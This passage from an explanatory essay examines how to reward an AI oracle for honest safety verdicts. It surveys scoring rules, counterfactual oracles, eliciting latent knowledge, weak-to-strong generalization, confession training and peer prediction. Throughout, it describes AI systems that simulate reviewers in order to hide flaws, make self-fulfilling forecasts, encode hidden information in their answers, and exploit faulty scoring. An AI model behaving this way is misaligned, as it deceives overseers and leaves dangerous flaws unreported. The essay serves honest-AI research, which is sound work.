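Chen and colleagues show with an example that ignoring the options nobody took can make lying profitable. A company chooses between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. The company pays the expert only for improving the forecast for the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims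 that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

They also prove that honesty about every option is strictly the forecaster's best strategy only if the decision maker takes each option with some probability above zero. (With a single expert there are exceptions, but they are too rare to be of much use.) A forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. The decision maker must also divide the score by the probability of taking the chosen option. If people build a rejected design with probability *r* and multiply its score by 1/*r*, the two factors cancel, and the oracle's expected score is the same as if they were certain to build it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question in each exam. Students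 will prepare evenly if the assistant might grade any question and gives more weight to the questions that are less likely to be graded.

In the plant case, suppose the oracle honestly flags all 100 dangerous designs, and people build each with a probability of 1%. They should expect to build one dangerous plant, and they have to multiply the oracle's score for any flagged design they build by 100. There is a 37% chance that they build none and learn nothing about these verdicts. If they do build one, it has only a 2% chance of an accident in its first year. Building each design with a probability of one in 10,000 would be safer, with an expected 0.01 dangerous plants, but then they would build none of the flagged designs in 99% of such batches, and they would have to multiply the score by 10,000.

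People also have to be willing to build designs they expect to fail. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take an action known to be bad is "possibly noncredible". An oracle that reasons about its payments might not believe that a company would build a plant the company expects to explode. A company might take that risk with a small plant in a desert, where the worst accident would destroy some equipment, but taking it with an engineered organism or a powerful AI would be reckless.

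If people only need the right decision, they can avoid random building by rewarding the oracle according to the result. Suppose it gains one point for a plant that works, loses 99 for one that fails, and gets nothing for a design it tells them to reject. Recommending a plant with risk *p* then earns it (1 − *p*) − 99*p*, or 1 − 100*p*, on average. That is positive only if *p* is below 1%, the limit worked out earlier for these stakes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the oracle shares in the project. By offering more shares at a range of prices, people can also learn how much the oracle thinks a share is worth.

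Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option. If a plant can only work or fail, this value reveals the risk of the one the oracle recommends. But the oracle has no incentive to report whether a rejected design has a 2% or a 90% risk of failure. Adding a Brier score for the chosen design would distort the recommendation, because the score favours whichever design's outcome is easiest to predict. The oracle would expect a penalty of 0.09 for recommending a plant with a 10% risk of failure, and none for recommending one that is certain to fail.

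Giving the oracle a stake in the result seems clearly better than random building for deciding whether to build, but it still relies on accidents to reveal flaws. If the oracle recommends all 30 plants with hidden flaws, there is a 55% chance that none of them has an accident in the first year, which leaves the oracle 30 points ahead. Training on first-year results would therefore more often than not reward it for concealing the flaws.

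Competition between oracles is another way to avoid random building. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes rewarding each of several predictors for doing better than the others, and choosing the option with the most favourable prediction. An oracle that is too optimistic about a design gets it built and then scores worse than a more accurate rival. In equilibrium, people always choose the best option. But predictions for the other options never affect anyone's score, so the oracles have no incentive either way to be honest about them.

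These results assume that the oracle cares only about its reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who want a particular decision, and proposes compensating them when the decision maker chooses something else. People could do this for an oracle only if they knew what it wanted.

### Answers that change the risk

The oracle's verdict might also change the risk. Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. Suppose a plant is already running, and its yearly risk of disaster is 10% if the oracle states 10%. If the oracle states 95%, the experienced operators resign, and the risk becomes 95%. Either forecast is accurate once the oracle states it. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and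 0.0475 for the second, so the oracle scores better by giving the forecast that makes a disaster more likely.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes after making it. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules can bring the best report as close as desired to an accurate one. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that do not.

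Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, change the set-up instead of the formula. They assume the worst about the oracle, which is that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and that it would value release above any other reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask a question, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody has read yet.
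2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, which happens rarely.
3. If the draw does not hide the answer, people shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and read the answer afterwards.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer, and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing something that would influence a reader. It does best by honestly forecasting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

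Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the ones people saw, because it was predicting what each company would have earned if nobody had seen the prediction. For plant safety this can be an advantage, since people want to know how dangerous a design is before they respond to the warning.

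The scoring system still needs an outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people really test the treatment whenever the draw hides the answer. In the plant case, people would have to build designs without reading the verdicts. If the draw hides 1% of 1,000 verdicts, they build ten designs, and one of them is dangerous on average. Leaving out the 70 designs whose flaws the reviewers can see would lower the expected number of dangerous plants to 0.3, and any dangerous plant they still built would have a hidden flaw. It would probably run for decades before that flaw caused an accident.

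Waiting for the outcome causes further problems. The oracle must care only about its reward for the current question, which for a question about forty years of operation would not be settled for forty years. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first oracle's answer, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second. Readers of *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing the work, asked why an oracle would not plan further ahead, for example by giving the same manipulative answer every time until somebody read it. The reply was that people write the reward and can train the oracle one question at a time. This determines what the oracle is rewarded for, but a trained system might come to pursue something else.

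Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be harmless. People read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle according to what happens. The oracle can't persuade them with a clever argument, but it still has an incentive to choose a self-fulfilling answer. The design works best if the right answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it. The question of whether to build a plant doesn't meet this condition, because if the oracle answers "no" and people don't build the plant, they can't observe whether the answer was right.

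The seven risk bands suggested earlier would be a short enough list of answers for one plant. Across 1,000 plants, though, the oracle's choices could carry about 2,800 bits, enough for some 350 characters of ordinary text. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and they recommend settling each reward before asking the next question. For plants, settling each reward could take decades.

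*Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, suggests using a comparison when a question has no clear standard of success. For example, to choose which research team to fund, people fund the oracle's pick and a randomly chosen team, and reward the oracle if its team does better. With plants, they would build the oracle's choice and a random design, which has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If sound plants never have accidents, the random plant has less than a 2% chance of an accident within ten years, so nearly every comparison would end in a tie or give no information about safety.

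### Substitutes for the real outcome

People could reward the oracle for predicting something they can observe without building the plant. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option. Their payment then doesn't depend on which option the decision maker chooses, so the decision maker never has to choose a bad one at random. Engineers could run the same tests on every plant design, whatever the oracle says about it, and score the oracle's predictions of the results.

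The weakness is that a model can pass its test even when the full-sized plant would fail. A model reactor built at one tenth scale in every dimension has a hundredth of the surface but a thousandth of the volume. It therefore has ten times as much surface per litre through which to lose heat, so a reaction that would run away in the full-sized reactor may stay cool in the model. An oracle that knows this will correctly predict that the model survives, and earn its reward without revealing the danger. Engineers can correct for effects they understand, for example by insulating the model, but a hidden flaw may depend on an effect they don't understand.

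A simulation is cheaper and can run for a thousand simulated years. But suppose a plant has a 40% risk of failing because of a by-product that the programmers left out of the simulation, so the simulated plant never fails. If people use the simulation to score the oracle's answer to "Is the plant safe?", an honest risk estimate of 40% gets a penalty of 0.16 under the Brier rule, and a false estimate of 0 gets none. They should therefore ask separately what the simulation will show and what the real plant will do. They can score only the first answer, so they still have no direct way to reward the second.

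Component tests have the advantage of using real parts. Engineers can burst a vessel or open a valve a thousand times, and reward the oracle for predicting the results correctly. This encourages honesty about the parts, but not about a shared weakness such as the frozen pressure line.

Random audits come closest to testing the verdict itself. People choose some designs at random and pay experts to spend months looking for flaws. An audit can reveal a flaw directly, without anyone building a dangerous plant and waiting for an accident that might take decades. People can audit some kinds of verdict more often than others, as long as they weight the scores like the teaching assistant's grades. If they audit a fifth of the designs called safe and a hundredth of those called dangerous, they multiply the scores for the first group by 5 and for the second by 100. Auditing 1% of all 1,000 designs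 would take ten investigations and include one flawed design on average.

However, the score is only as accurate as the investigation. Suppose months of work let the experts find 10 of the 30 flaws that ordinary reviewers miss. An oracle that honestly reports those 10 now scores better than one that conceals them, so investigating some of the designs does improve the oracle's incentives. For the other 20, the experts find nothing and record the design as sound. The oracle then loses 0.81 points on each audited design if it gives an honest verdict of 90%, and loses nothing if it gives a false verdict of 0.

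Shen and colleagues had similar evidence for the patients whose outcomes nobody could know. Three to five experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered. The researchers treat these estimates as a record of what experts believe, not as the truth. When the researchers trained their model to agree more closely with the experts on these patients, it generally became less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known.

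## Rewarding the oracle by reviewers' answers

When auditors find nothing wrong with a flawed design, the oracle's score depends on their conclusion rather than on the design. Developers can also deliberately score the oracle by people's conclusions instead of by outcomes. Reviewers study a design, decide whether they think it is safe, and reward the oracle for agreeing with them. They can label as many designs as they have time for without building any, but the oracle then earns its reward by predicting the reviewers' answers.

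### What the reviewers would have to know

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about this difficulty as "informed oversight". The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Informed oversight* describes it with two agents. Agent A produces an answer *y*, and agent B rewards A with B(*y*). B's reward is meant to make A do its best on a true measure of quality, U(*y*), which for an oracle would be the accuracy of its verdict. This works if B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the direction of B's error. If A can predict it, A gains by choosing answers that B overrates.

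According to Arbital, a reviewer can misjudge an AI's work even if the reviewer is smarter than the AI. Suppose reviewers ask an AI for an original safety analysis, and it copies one from an obscure report about a different plant. A brilliant reviewer who has never seen that report may rate the copy highly, while the AI has the information that would change the rating. The oracle's reviewers are also less capable than the oracle. They overrate the verdict "safe" on 30 designs, and the oracle can identify those designs.

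LessWrong's entry *informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, in which B sees A's thought process as well as its answer, so that B has all the information A has. But B would then have to understand how A's mind works, and a solution that assumed little about A's mind would be more useful.

Another proposal, which Christiano suggested and Saunders discusses in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to add a bonus to the reviewers' rating when the oracle gives an informative explanation. The bonus may not be enough if a good explanation lowers the rating. If the oracle gets one point for a verdict the reviewers accept and half a point for an informative explanation, it scores higher by calling a flawed plant safe and explaining nothing than by reporting a flaw they won't believe.

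*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If reviewers would notice a certain lie only once in 1,000 tries, they multiply the penalty by 1,000 when they catch it. This could help with flaws that a tired reviewer sometimes overlooks. Reviewers have no chance of detecting the 30 hidden flaws, so increasing the penalty has no effect on lies about them.

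### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the problem more specific in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a proposed series of actions. The AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to the people reviewing it.

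A forecast can look good because the diamond is safe, or because somebody will put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to distinguish these cases internally, at least to some extent, or it couldn't forecast the camera's images correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The problem of getting the reporter to answer honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

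The obvious method is to train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they don't, which is a form of easy-to-hard generalisation. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents the situation and translating that representation into human terms may be the most natural way to answer. They call a reporter that answers this way the direct translator. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "out of the country".

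But a very different reporter, the human simulator, would do equally well in training. It uses only the forecast pictures and the planned actions to predict what a person would conclude. If the camera will show a picture of a diamond, it answers that the diamond is there, even when the predictor has computed that a thief will have taken it. It can do this without any wish to deceive, because people made the training labels by looking at pictures and drawing conclusions, and it imitates that process.

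### Counting the labels

The reviewers label 70 of the 1,000 plant designs dangerous and 930 safe, but 30 of the "safe" labels are wrong. For simplicity, assume the oracle also answers only "safe" or "dangerous".

| Designs | Direct translator agrees with the labels | Human simulator agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 970 | 1,000 |
| The 970 that reviewers judge correctly | 970 | 970 |
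| The 30 with hidden flaws | 0 | 30 |

If people score the oracle on all 1,000 labels, lying about the hidden flaws earns it 30 extra points. If they train it only on the 970 correct labels, the two kinds of oracle score the same, because they differ only on the other 30 designs, whose hidden flaws people need the oracle to find.

People can't draw up the list of 970 because they don't know which 30 designs to leave out. They could keep only designs so simple that they feel sure of every label, but a single hidden flaw among those would make the human simulator outscore the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues think a few errors can be acceptable if something else about the training favours honesty. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, for instance, they would tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. About 3.2% of the 930 designs labelled safe have a hidden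 flaw, which is more than 300 times one in 10,000.

They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that a different answer is better. The reviewers might then leave all 930 designs unscored, since any of them could have a flaw they cannot see. This would never penalise an honest warning, but it would leave only the 70 dangerous designs in the training data, so an oracle that called every plant dangerous would get full marks. The reviewers would need some designs they know are safe, such as a plant that only mixes salt and water, and these may teach the oracle little about difficult chemistry.

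Mistakes that nobody can predict do less harm. As Friedl and colleagues note, a system may still have an incentive to be honest if the errors in its feedback are mere noise. Suppose the reviewers overlooked three flaws in ten purely at random. An oracle that was certain of a flaw would do best to answer "dangerous", because the reviewers would agree seven times in ten. This works less well when the oracle states a probability *q*. If people apply the Brier score to the reviewers' label, its expected penalty is

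0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The oracle would report a certain danger as a 70% risk. Reviewers who knew how often they overlook flaws could correct for this by dividing by 0.7. With a hidden flaw, the reviewers always choose the label "safe", the best report is 0, and there is nothing to correct.

### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues turned this reasoning into theorems. In their model, an evaluator forms a best guess at the answer to a question, and the system gets one point if its answer matches the guess and none otherwise. Because the evaluator may be a person, a panel or a program, Friedl and colleagues call a system that reproduces the evaluator's guesses an evaluation simulator.

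Theorem 5.1 states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the truth, given the information it has, differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. The oracle faces such a mistake with every hidden flaw. A system is robustly capable if its answers have the highest possible expected reward under all the training conditions. The reward depends only on whether the system's answer matches the evaluator's, so the best answer is always whatever the evaluator is most likely to think. When this differs from what the system believes, a system that gets the most reward has to state something it doesn't believe.

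The theorem covers almost all environments with a single answer and a single reward, provided that the system and its questioners again share the same variables and that the best way of answering depends on the circumstances.

A more important assumption for the oracle is that its answer affects the reward only through whether it matches the evaluator's opinion, so the evaluator must form that opinion without being swayed by the answer. This excludes the kind of persuasion that Wen and colleagues looked for, but it also excludes an honest oracle convincing reviewers by pointing out a flaw. Honesty can therefore earn a reward that the theorem leaves out when reviewers can confirm the flaw once they hear of it. For other flaws, the assumption is close to true.

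Theorem 5.2 applies even if the evaluator judges perfectly during training. It assumes only that the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions, and that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that is trained on an engineer's labels, all of them right, to judge whether programs are correct. People then use it on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The labels fit "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" equally well.

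This result is modest, despite the word "impossibility" in the paper's title. A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either one. Anyone who agrees that a strategy is indifferent has already accepted most of the conclusion. The proof also shows that an evaluation simulator with a perfect training record exists, so developers cannot rule it out by collecting more correct labels of the same kind.

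The theorem does not establish how likely the bad result is. It rules out only a guarantee of an honest oracle, so it is consistent with a strategy that produces one 999,999 times in a million and with one that almost never does. It also does not cover strategies that are not indifferent, in which something besides the answers favours an honest system. Developers might, for example, penalise a reporter for the amount of computation it uses. Friedl and colleagues offer no such strategy and report no experiments.

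They also explain why a proper scoring rule would not solve the problem even if people had the outcomes to apply it. The rule only covers questions that will be scored, whereas in ELK the system must keep answering honestly after training, when nobody scores it. If the oracle learned only to maximise its score, we could infer little from its training about how it will judge a design that it knows nobody will check.

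### Repairs and how they break

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for solving ELK with a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a human simulator. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, even if it is unlikely, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited others to submit proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. The prizes went to proposals that survived every counterexample published up to then, but the organisation found new counterexamples to those.

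One of many proposals for improving the labels is to have a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9, while an observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer and lose points. For plant designs, one team of engineers could build in flaws and label them to train a system that would otherwise learn to imitate a second team.

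The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an ideal observer checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets full marks because people invented every trick in the training data, but it would still fail to report a trick that relied on physics no human knows.

People could try to learn the unknown physics with the help of AI assistants, which Christiano and colleagues generously assume are honest and useful. Even so, the assistants might not keep up with the oracle's training. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. This may discover regularities with less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If reviewers with assistants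 could recognise 95 of the 100 flaws before their budget ran out, the oracle could simulate those reviewers and leave the other five unreported.

This counterexample shows that the proposal is not a complete solution, but people deciding whether to build plants should still want the assistants, because catching 25 of the 30 hidden flaws would cut the number of dangerous plants from 30 to five. This argument is weaker for a design such as a very powerful AI, where one missed flaw could kill everyone.

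A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt the best predictive model of the world that gradient descent can find, and use it to label the training data. But this model may not contain anything that obviously corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People could use it to predict the camera's pictures and still not know how to use it to find out where the diamond is.

Several entrants instead hoped to train a system on the judgements of better and better reviewers and have it extrapolate to the truth. But after training on reviewers of levels 1 to 10, the system might only simulate a reviewer of level 12. If that reviewer would also miss some of the flaws, nothing in the training would push the system to do better.

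Other proposals keep the same labels and try to make the human simulator harder to learn. It seems to need a complete model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, so developers could penalise complexity. Christiano and colleagues show why this can fail with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. They imagine people who can see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and who think in terms of objects, such as a small one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks single cells. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so its dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator only has to store the rules by which people expect the objects to behave, and these grow more slowly, so the direct translator is more complex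 when the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computation seems more promising. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, whereas the human simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. But if the predictor's picture of the world has ten trillion parts, finding the relevant ones could take more work than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues did not consider this objection conclusive, because there might be a set of training questions that the direct translator could answer with less total computation than the human simulator. They left the search for such a set to further research.

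A variant penalises the reporter for waiting for the predictor to finish. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator seems to need the finished pictures. This variant fails if a careful thief sabotages the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the sabotage, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether it is. A reporter under pressure to answer early would answer "safe". Reviewers' opinions about a plant could also be predictable early. If they approve every design that follows the standard code, the oracle can predict their label without modelling the reaction.

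Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary. If two situations look the same on camera but the diamond is missing in one of them, the human simulator gives the same answer twice and the direct translator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can produce variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the situations that people would consider possible, so its answers vary without being informative. Suppose the reviewers suspect that about 30 of the 930 apparently sound plants have hidden flaws, and the oracle flags 30 of them at random. To the reviewers, this looks just like an honest oracle's output, but on average only about one of the 30 warnings would be right.

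To prevent this, people could require the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could then encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People can remove the more obvious channels by allowing only short answers and leaving out irrelevant questions. They cannot remove all of them, because whether somebody has tampered with the camera is a relevant question that they also cannot check.

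Another prize-winning idea is to penalise the oracle when its answers jump between similar situations. For example, a thief might put up a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To penalise such jumps, developers would need to know which situations are similar. Similarity between the predictor's internal states is a poor guide, because a predictor that stored its knowledge as sentences could reverse the meaning of one with a change as small as adding the word "not".

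Most of these counterexamples rely on the assumption that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating the AI's knowledge. Where translation is easier, a penalty on complexity or computation favours the honest reporter. Nobody has shown which is easier in general, and the answer may well differ between subjects. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a solution for the worst case is possible.

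### Whether training finds the best-rewarded policy

Both the table of labels and Theorem 5.1 compare finished systems by their rewards. But training starts with one system and changes it gradually, rather than searching all possible systems for the one with the highest reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, and need not produce a system that seeks reward. On this view, an oracle might learn early to report what it believes, because this scores 970 points out of 1,000, and never discover the policy that would score all 1,000.

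The Alignment Research Center says a similar view is common among machine-learning researchers. In this view, developers make a system honest early in training, while people can still check its answers, and it stays honest because that takes a smaller change at each later step than becoming dishonest would. One group of prize-winning proposals would apply this idea by training a series of predictors, each a little more capable than the last, and keeping each new reporter as close as possible to the previous one.

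The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of thinking. Suppose an oracle has always reasoned about reactors with ordinary chemistry, and then begins to use a different theory for a few designs. Its old dictionary doesn't cover the new theory, and writing a second one may be a larger step than adding a simulation of the reviewers. The oracle might therefore answer dishonestly about whatever it works out with the new theory, while remaining honest about the rest. Even a long record of honest answers would then give the reviewers no evidence about the designs that involve the new theory.

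Learning to simulate people may also take little extra training. A system that predicts the world well already needs a good model of how people behave, and Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained together with such a predictor could reuse that model. This is especially true of language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. An oracle based on one would start its training with a fair model of what engineers overlook.

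Turner's argument shows that a system need not become a simulator just because simulators score higher, which is a gap between Theorem 5.1 and practice. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the system will stay honest. The 30 wrong labels all push in the same direction, and longer training gives them more time to affect the system. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find, even with perfect labels.

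### Training on easy questions and on flawed labels

Experiments can show how present systems tend to handle hard questions after training on easier ones that people can answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using open language models of up to 70 billion parameters. They ranked questions by difficulty in several ways, such as by school grade, then trained some models on only easy questions and others on hard questions with correct answers. On hard test questions, the models trained on easy questions usually improved 70% to 100% as much as those trained on hard ones.

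This suggests that a model doesn't need hard examples to apply what it knows to hard questions. As with sandwiching, the result is much weaker evidence about honesty, because experts knew all the answers. A model that had learned to say what a well-informed person would say would have scored as well as one that reported its own beliefs. Their answers could differ only on questions where the people who wrote the answer key were wrong.

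Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to the reviewers' situation by using labels with mistakes in them. Working at OpenAI, they let a small language model play the supervisor and a large one the student:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, after which it still made many mistakes.
2. The small model labelled new questions, and they trained the large model on those labels.
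3. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right and the student would get 75% after training on correct answers, the gap is 15 points. A student that gets 72% has recovered 12 of those points, or 80%.

On 22 language tasks, with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and a student from the GPT-4 family, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

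So a strong model doesn't always copy its supervisor's mistakes. If an oracle judging the plants likewise recovered 80% of the gap between 970 and 1,000 correct verdicts, it would report 24 of the 30 hidden flaws. But the percentage doesn't show which mistakes the student avoided. A student can easily ignore random mistakes, and an oracle could do the same if reviewers overlooked flaws at random. The reviewers' mistakes follow a pattern, though, because they miss the same chemistry every time.

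Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for the student models in their experiments. Human writing is full of human errors, so a model is exposed to them long before anyone trains it on reviewers' labels. The experiments also used models that are now several generations old. A more capable student might recover more of the gap or imitate errors better, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

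### A separate reward for confessing

Developers can also leave the reward for the main answer as it is and ask the system afterwards whether it was honest. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answered, they asked it for a confession, a report on how fully it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. The model could therefore admit to cheating on a task without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

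The researchers then tested the model in situations where it might invent facts, ignore instructions, exploit a faulty scoring system or pursue a hidden aim. Averaged over these tests, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases, for instance, this figure would mean that it failed to confess in 44% of them. The model often confessed honestly after a dishonest answer, and training improved this modestly.

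Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. This is reasonable when a model has deleted a failing test from a program, because the judge can find the deletion and a convincing cover story takes more effort than an admission.

With a separate reward for confessing, the oracle can admit a dishonest verdict without losing the reward for the verdict itself. It could call a flawed plant safe, earn its point for agreeing with the reviewers, and then confess that it expects the cooling to fail. But a judge has to score the confession, and a judge who can't see the flaw either will think the "safe" verdict was honest and the confession false. An oracle that simulates the judge will therefore claim that it believed its verdict.

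The confession might still be easier to get right than the verdict, because "Did you say what you believe?" is the same question for every design and involves no chemistry. Developers can train the oracle on many cases where they know it has said something it doesn't believe, and it may then also admit to any such statements about the 30 plants. They would again be relying on easy-to-hard generalisation, which researchers could measure in the published tests only where they already knew what the model had done.

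## Rewarding agreement between independent oracles

A judge who cannot see a flaw cannot tell whether a confession is true, but a second oracle may be able to see the flaw. People could keep two oracles from communicating, ask both about every design, and reward them based on how their verdicts compare. Nobody would need to know which designs are flawed or build a plant to find out.

The simplest reward is one point whenever the two verdicts match. Suppose 10% of designs have a dangerous flaw, each oracle correctly judges 90% of the flawed designs and 90% of the sound ones, and their errors are independent. Two honest oracles then agree on 82% of the designs. But an honest oracle also calls 82% of the designs safe, so a partner that calls everything safe agrees with it just as often. If both call everything safe, they always agree and earn more than they would by being honest.

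### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Economists worked out a better rule while looking for ways to get honest product reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a buyer who has a bad experience with a seller everyone else praises. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the website pays her for agreeing with other buyers, she will keep her bad experience to herself.

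Under their method, called peer prediction, the website uses her report to calculate how likely another buyer is to give each possible report. It then pays her by a proper scoring rule, based on what the other buyer reports. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good product satisfies 85% of buyers while a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should think that another buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so if the website paid for agreement, she would claim to be satisfied. Under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, that claim would lead the website to predict a 71% chance that the other buyer is satisfied, which is too high, and her expected score would be −0.75. If she reports her bad experience, the website predicts 54% and her expected score rises to −0.69.

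Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning each rater does best by being honest if all the others are. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that raters' experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that a different experience leads to a different prediction about the next rater. The website also has to know how often good and bad products satisfy people.

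Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, doesn't need that knowledge. It asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who thinks a plant is dangerous will take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, and will therefore expect people in general to underestimate how common it is. If 30% of people say "dangerous" and the typical prediction was 15%, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), Prelec could guarantee an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many participants, though others later adapted his idea to small groups.

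### A source, a target and an expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues explained the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. When the puzzle appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 1982, even the people who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. A person who knows no mathematics could therefore find the better mathematician by comparing how well the two predict each other's answers.

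Participants might lie about their answers, though, so in Qiu and colleagues' method they only answer the question, and a separate model makes the predictions:

1. Several participants answer the same question.
2. One of them acts as the source and another as the target.
3. A model called the expert, which can be much weaker than the participants, gives a probability for the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.
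4. The source earns the improvement in the expert's prediction, which is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

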